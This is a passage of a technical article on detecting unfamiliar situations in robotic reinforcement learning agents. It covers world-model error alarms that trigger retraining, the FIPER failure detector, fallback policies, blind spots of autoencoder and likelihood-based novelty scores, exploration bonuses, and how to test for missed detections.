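If the change is permanent, a robot that falls back to a cautious policy will stay slow indefinitely. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) use the alarm to start retraining instead.

The agent runs DreamerV3. At each step, its world model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, and the agent later compares these predictions with what happened. It tracks the average error for observations and for rewards separately. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling average, the world model and the policy start training again on new experience only. Retraining stops once the errors, the task reward and several internal training signals have settled.

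In a simulation of a two-legged walker, the researchers halved the gear ratio of a random joint. The walker kept falling over, but within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time, it was walking again with slightly less reward than before. The researchers also cut the motor speed in one hind leg of ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot, by two thirds. Its gait stabilized after about 5,000 steps on average. In one failed run, the training signals never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt.

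The third test used a physical one-tenth-scale model car, with a policy trained in simulation for 10 million steps. On the real track, the observation error jumped at once, and the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving was stable after about eight minutes of retraining, and the reward had returned to its simulation level after roughly 40,000 steps (just over half an hour at 20 steps per second).

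Then the researchers put socks on the car's rear wheels. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by around 20%, but the average observation error hardly moved. The error for one reading, the car's rate of turning, rose sharply, but averaging it with the other readings hid most of the increase. If one of 20 readings has ten times its usual error and the others don't change, the average rises by only 45%. Separate alarms for each reading would detect this, but they would also produce more false alarms, which was probably RIQN's problem too.

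A rolling average may hide slow changes too. If a tyre wears down over several weeks, the average rises with the error, so no single step may ever be three standard deviations away from it. Domberg and Schildbach tested only sudden changes. Adding a fixed reference from the day of deployment would be sensible.

An agent that retrains while it works will also make mistakes while it works. Domberg and Schildbach say that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and that this often rules the method out for real machines. Hitting a wall a few dozen times is acceptable for a model car but not for a delivery van.

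### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Several of the changes in Zollicoffer and colleagues' tests made the games easier for the agent. Unlimited oxygen in Seaquest removed one of the main ways to die, and the modified Kangaroo had no monkeys attacking the player. The alarm correctly detected that something had changed, but stopping the agent would have been pointless.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) describes a grid world in which lava becomes safe to walk on, opening a shortcut. The lava looks the same, so an agent that avoids it sees nothing unexpected. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut.

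Römer and colleagues designed their alarm, FIPER, to distinguish unfamiliar situations from dangerous ones. It monitors robots that imitate demonstrations. The robots' policies generate several future actions at once and can often handle objects somewhat different from those in the demonstrations. An alarm for every unfamiliar object would interrupt many attempts that were about to succeed, so FIPER also requires signs of uncertainty in the policy's choice of actions.

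FIPER uses two scores. The first is RND error, computed on features from the policy's own image encoder, so the score concentrates on what the policy can use. The second is the entropy of the policy's actions. FIPER samples many action sequences from the policy for the same observation and measures how widely they are scattered.

Variance would be a poor measure of this. If half of the sampled actions steer 30° to the left of an obstacle and half steer 30° to the right, the variance is 900, even though the actions follow two clear plans. If the angles were spread evenly between those extremes, the variance would be only 300, but many of the actions would hit the obstacle. Entropy ranks the two cases correctly. With 5° bins, it is about 0.69 for the two plans and 2.48 for the even spread.

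FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. The thresholds come from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The researchers tested it on sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing the sizes, shapes and starting positions of the objects.

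The next table compares different versions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two preceding columns, and the alarm time is a fraction of the maximum run length.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Varies over the run, conformal | 72% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
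| Both scores | Constant, conformal | 59% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Either score | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 100% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Either score | Varies over the run, conformal | 98% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Either score | Constant, conformal | 93% | 43% | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Requiring both scores reduces false alarms. The best earlier method in the comparison had a balanced accuracy of 0.69 and raised its alarms at 0.35, slightly later than FIPER.

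Römer and colleagues prefer the version in the first row, which interrupts 35% of successful runs and has no conformal guarantee. Even the constant threshold interrupted 13%, although the targets ranged from 1% to 10%. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee applies only to runs like the recorded ones and the tests included successes with unfamiliar objects. However, users would most like a guarantee when the objects are unfamiliar.

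The results for individual tasks also show a need for both scores less clearly than the averages do. In the chair-pushing task, each score alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and together they reached 0.96. In the two block tasks and with the T-shaped object, action entropy alone did about as well as the combination. RND alone was close to useless with the T-shaped object, with a balanced accuracy of 0.55, because it flagged almost every run.

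The action score may not carry over to reinforcement learning agents. Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, and Zollicoffer and colleagues found only a weak relationship between their novelty score and the entropy of DreamerV2's policy. An agent like theirs could remain just as decisive after its environment changes, so an alarm based on uncertainty in its actions might go off too late.

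### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is the obvious response to an alarm, and often a good one for a small indoor robot. *GONet* (2018) uses a generative model to estimate from camera images whether a robot can safely drive ahead. It can serve as an automatic emergency stop that keeps the robot from hitting things or falling down stairs.

Stopping works for a wheeled robot at the top of the stairs because it is safe standing still, but a car that stops in fast traffic is in danger, and a four-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over. The designer has to find out which states are safe to stop in and give the agent a way to reach one after the alarm, even though its policy may no longer handle the surroundings well.

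The fallback also needs time to act. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. At 20 steps per second, a detection delay of ten steps adds another metre. If a cautious policy takes over from one that drives 50% faster, it starts at the higher speed and needs 2.25 times the braking distance it would need at its own speed. The fallback therefore has to work from the states in which alarms occur, and a test that always starts it from a standstill won't show whether it does.

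Less drastic responses avoid some of these problems. The agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) keeps moving when pedestrians behave in an unfamiliar way, but avoids them more cautiously. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that discard the rest of a planned action sequence and replan once predictions and observations diverge. Others go back to an earlier subtask. One system, Back to the Familiar Future, prepares a set of familiar future states at the start of a task and steers towards one of them after something goes wrong.

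Wang and colleagues also note that an alarm during a correct execution has a downside, which should influence the threshold. Suppose stopping in an empty corridor is 1% as bad as a collision. If stopping reliably prevents the collision, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. On a busy road, where an unexpected stop might be 30% as bad as a collision, the chance would have to exceed 30%. A novelty score doesn't provide that probability, so the designer has to estimate it from records of what happened after earlier alarms, including some after which the robot carried on.

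How long an agent should keep trying to adapt after an alarm depends on whether help is available. Domberg and Schildbach compare an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. If a joint fails, the inspection robot should relearn just enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could damage the equipment around it. No mechanic can reach the rover, so if it gets stuck, it has to keep experimenting, even at the risk of damaging itself further.

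## Checking for unfamiliar states that score as familiar

False alarms are easy to notice because the robot stops or slows down, but a missed change may leave no sign until something goes wrong. The designer therefore has to look deliberately for unfamiliar states with low scores.

### Autoencoders that copy what they have never seen

An autoencoder's error should be high on unfamiliar images because its code is too short to store their unusual features. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this expectation can fail completely. Suppose each input is two numbers, and in every training example the two are equal, as in (1, 1) or (3, 3). The autoencoder can encode each input as the average of its two numbers and decode it by outputting that average twice. The point (1000, 1000) then has an error of zero, although it is far from the training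 data, while the much closer point (1, 2) has a squared error of 0.5.

The proof covers linear autoencoders, but many common networks also become linear far enough from their training data. RND can have zero error at an unvisited point for a similar reason.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. By decoding codes away from those of the training images, they found an image that looked like none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. This shows that such blind spots exist, but it doesn't show that a robot will often encounter one, because a camera is unlikely to produce that image. The blind spots also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting parameters. Some disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next, so a test of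 one version of a network is weak evidence about a later version.

A more common problem is that simple images can score as familiar even when they are new, because flat surfaces are easy to copy. Suppose an autoencoder trained on corridors with intricate wallpaper has an error of 0.05 per pixel there, but only 0.01 in a bare white room it has never seen. The mean squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.0001, so the new room's novelty score is 1/25 of the familiar corridors' score.

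### Generative models that prefer the wrong images

Scores based on probability can fail in the same way. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a generative model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured how many bits the model would need to encode each value in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photographs from CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits per value, while photographs of house numbers needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house-number images needed about 3,300 fewer bits each, even though they were unfamiliar to the model.

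Like Glow, variational autoencoders and a third type of model scored house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles after training on CIFAR-10. Glow did so throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. A model trained on house numbers did not score the animals and vehicles as more familiar.

Simplicity seems to explain much of this. A model that has learned that neighbouring pixels usually match can give a high likelihood to any smooth image. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and how well it compresses, with the highest likelihoods for images of a single colour. A robot that used negative log-probability as its novelty score might therefore give its lowest score to the black image from a broken camera.

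Another explanation is that the most likely single image can be one that never occurs. Suppose the robot's 7,056 pixels vary independently around grey, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The uniformly grey image has the highest density, but nearly every real image lies at a distance of about √7,056 = 84 from it. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* gives a score that allows for this, |log p(x) − H|, where H is the average log-likelihood of held-out familiar images. The score is high for images whose likelihood is unusually high or low, but a new image with an ordinary likelihood would still pass as familiar.

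In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain how these models can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images yet never generate them. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a thin spike can have a high density and still contain almost no probability. For an image with a single pixel, a spike 0.0001 wide with a density of 100 would contain only 1% of the probability. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images lie in such thin regions. They estimate the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while remaining likely under the model, and they accept the image as familiar only if both this number and the likelihood are high.

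The table gives each method's AUC with the same type of model, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers unfamiliar | Trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood corrected for image complexity | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio with a second model | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Likelihood and number of directions | 0.936 | 0.987 |

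The two older corrections made the easy case worse, and a designer who tested only the well-known failure would have missed this. The newer method doesn't fully solve the problem either. Its AUC was only 0.655 when the model had trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were faces.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, modelled an image classifier's features instead of pixels and found that likelihood then did about as well as leading detection methods. This is encouraging for agents that compute their scores from latent states, although the features must retain whatever has changed. Newer models can still miss unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the training error of a diffusion transformer, a recent type of image generator, was a very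 poor way to detect pictures of textures.

### Exploration bonuses that vanish too soon

An exploring agent has a related problem when its predictor generalises too well. After enough training on the first few rooms, an RND predictor may also match the target network in rooms the agent has never entered. The novelty bonus for those rooms then disappears, so the agent has no incentive to explore them.

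Pecháč and colleagues tested this without training a new agent. They collected 2,700 states from a game of Montezuma's Revenge, trained each novelty model only on the states up to a given moment, and scored the states that came later. RND's signal shrank towards zero. In self-supervised network distillation, where the target network also learns, unseen states kept much higher scores than seen ones, and the scores peaked when a new room was coming up. The comparison with seen states is essential because a changing target could keep every score high.

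The method has three versions, which differ in how the target learns:

- SND-V is the version described earlier, which learns from altered copies of images.
- SND-STD makes the features of consecutive images more alike than those of images from different moments.
- SND-VIC also brings consecutive images together, but requires each output to vary across images and discourages outputs from duplicating one another.

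All three make the predictor's task harder, because knowing the target's output for one image says less about its output for a similar one.

The researchers tested ten games, six from Atari and four from Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. The table shows average reward in six of the ten, with every increase in the game score counted as 1.

| Game | RND | SND-V | SND-STD | SND-VIC |
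|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5.33 | 8.87 | 7.76 | 8.45 |
| Gravitar | 6.63 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 10.05 |
| Solaris | 3.84 | 3.96 | 11.61 | 10.85 |
| Coinrun | 0.25 | 9.40 | 9.40 | 2.55 |
| Jumper | 0.03 | 9.22 | 9.76 | 9.76 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SND-VIC had a higher average than RND in nine of the ten games, though the difference in Venture could easily be due to chance. Pitfall! shows a drawback of greater sensitivity. Its rooms look alike and contain creatures that blink or move at random, and Pecháč and colleagues think this movement wrongly registered as novelty. The bonus faded very slowly in that game but did not lead the agents to any reward.

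### Small changes in large images

A small object can make it unsafe for a robot to drive on, yet barely change an error averaged over the whole image. For *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022), Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues drove a patrol robot through corridors with 16 kinds of anomaly, including people, puddles and small screws on the floor. The camera images were 512 by 512 pixels, but the autoencoder received 64 by 64 versions.

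A screw that covers 200 pixels in the original covers about three in the smaller version. If the autoencoder is wrong by 0.5 on each of those three, the screw adds 0.75 to the total squared error, or 0.00018 to the average over 4,096 pixels. An ordinary error of 0.05 per pixel gives an average squared error of 0.0025, so the screw raises the average by only 7%, which normal differences in lighting could easily hide.

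The autoencoder's AUC was 0.67 over all 16 kinds of anomaly. A model that estimated the probability of the autoencoder's 128-number codes reached 0.73. Both figures combine results for people and screws, so they do not show how often either score missed the screws.

One remedy is to average the error over small blocks and use the highest block average as the score. In a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the same screw would raise the average from 0.0025 to about 0.014. But the robot would be checking 64 blocks instead of one image, so it would need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

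This remedy also assumes that the error appears where the new object is. Feeney and Hughes (2021) tested a version of that assumption in *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization*. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 0 to 4 and treated 5 to 9 as novel. For each image, they identified the ten pixels with the largest reconstruction error and the ten that would most change the total error if altered. The two sets shared more than half their pixels in 19% of familiar images and only 8% of novel ones.

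Every pixel of the copy depends on the entire code, so an odd stroke in one place can spoil the copy somewhere else. However, nobody had marked which part of each digit was novel, so neither set of pixels can be treated as the correct answer. The test casts doubt on whether error maps locate the novel part, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong. A designer can check this directly by placing an object at a known position and seeing whether the error rises there.

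### Models that keep learning

A model that keeps training after deployment can learn the changes it was meant to detect. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies that were present in their training data. A robot that adds every new image to its training data will add any anomalies too.

Slow changes are the worst case. Suppose wear on a wheel adds 0.01 to the world model's error at every step, while training removes 5% of the current error. The error levels off at 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.3 never goes off, however worn the wheel becomes. A copy of the model frozen at deployment would reveal the accumulated change. The designer can let the working model adapt and use the frozen copy only for the alarm, replacing it after someone has inspected the robot.

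*Forgetting* is the reverse fault, in which training on new data raises the error on old data. For example, training the two-number RND predictor, whose target is x₁ − 2x₂, on the point (1, 0) left it with weights of 1 and 0. If it now trains only on (1, 1), where the target is −1, both weights fall by 1, to 0 and −1. The prediction at (1, 1) is then correct, but the squared error at (1, 0) is back to 1, its value before any training. Training on both points together would give weights of 1 and −2, with no error at either point.

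Mixing stored examples from earlier experience into each round of training reduces forgetting. The designer can detect forgetting by regularly measuring the prediction error on a fixed set of old images.

### Measuring missed detections

A test for missed changes needs ordinary runs as well as altered ones:

1. Record familiar runs, and keep some of them out of both training and threshold setting.
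2. Repeat the held-out runs with one factor changed, first slightly and then more strongly, using the same random seed.
3. For each kind and strength of change, count the runs in which the alarm never went off or went off too late to help.
4. Score the same runs with a second method of a different type, and look for changes that only one of the two detects.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran a similar test in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing whose state is eight numbers. They fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary flights and tested them on nine kinds of change, with 20 flights for each kind. The change began at step 166 of flights that could last up to 500 steps.

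They compared each altered flight with the same steps of an unaltered one because some scores rise during any flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an average AUC of 0.90 when they compared steps after the change with steps before it. Its AUC was 0.54 when they compared the steps after the change with the same steps of unaltered flights.

The table shows the detector with the best AUC for six of the changes. *Dynamics error* is the error of an ensemble that predicts the next state from the current one and the action. *State density* measures how common a state was in the ordinary flights, and *recent statistics* summarises the last few readings. A delay of 334 steps means the alarm did not go off before the end.

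| Change | Best detector | AUC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Engine command stuck | State density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements enlarged | Dynamics error | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | Dynamics error | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Sensor readings arrive late | Dynamics error | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Dynamics error | 0.636 | 334.0 |

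Dynamics error had the best average AUC over all nine changes (0.874), but its alarm usually came very late or not at all. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out ordinary data, and few altered steps exceeded that score. The procedure therefore counts missed runs instead of relying on AUC.

A second score, based on recent statistics, helped with some changes. It detected the enlarged movements after 27 steps on average, with an AUC of 0.899, and the gradual version after 81 steps. For the main-engine change, the fastest alarm took 146 steps, but its AUC was 0.47, so it may have gone off for unrelated reasons. Late readings are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary state that arrives at the wrong time.

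Detection also depends on the size of the change. Dynamics error had an AUC of 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 120% larger. Reporting only the second figure would hide how poorly dynamics error detects small changes.

All these results come from one game and one trained policy, so a designer should repeat the test on the actual robot. Twenty runs per change is also a small sample. Even if the alarm catches the change in all twenty, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

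### Changes nobody thought of

A test can include only the changes its designers thought of. Järve and colleagues cite a proof that no detector can learn from familiar data alone to recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar input perfectly. A low miss rate therefore applies to the changes tested and, with less confidence, to others that affect the robot's readings in similar ways.

Adjusting a detector to the listed changes makes it harder to judge how well it handles others. When Mantegazza and colleagues added examples of known anomalies to the training of their probability model, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80. Most of the improvement was on the kinds of anomaly included in training. Detection of other kinds improved only slightly, and only when training included more than six kinds. The designer should therefore keep several kinds of change out of all training and tuning, and test the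 detector on them once, at the end. Ideally, someone who did not build the detector should choose them.

Searching for unfamiliar inputs with low scores can find blind spots that nobody thought to test for. Bouman and Heskes suggest generating images from the autoencoder's codes and adjusting them to find unfamiliar ones with a low error. A person still has to judge whether each image is unfamiliar, and a search that finds nothing does not prove there are no blind spots. Once the robot is in use, the designer should also examine every failure that happened while the score was low and add its cause to the next test.
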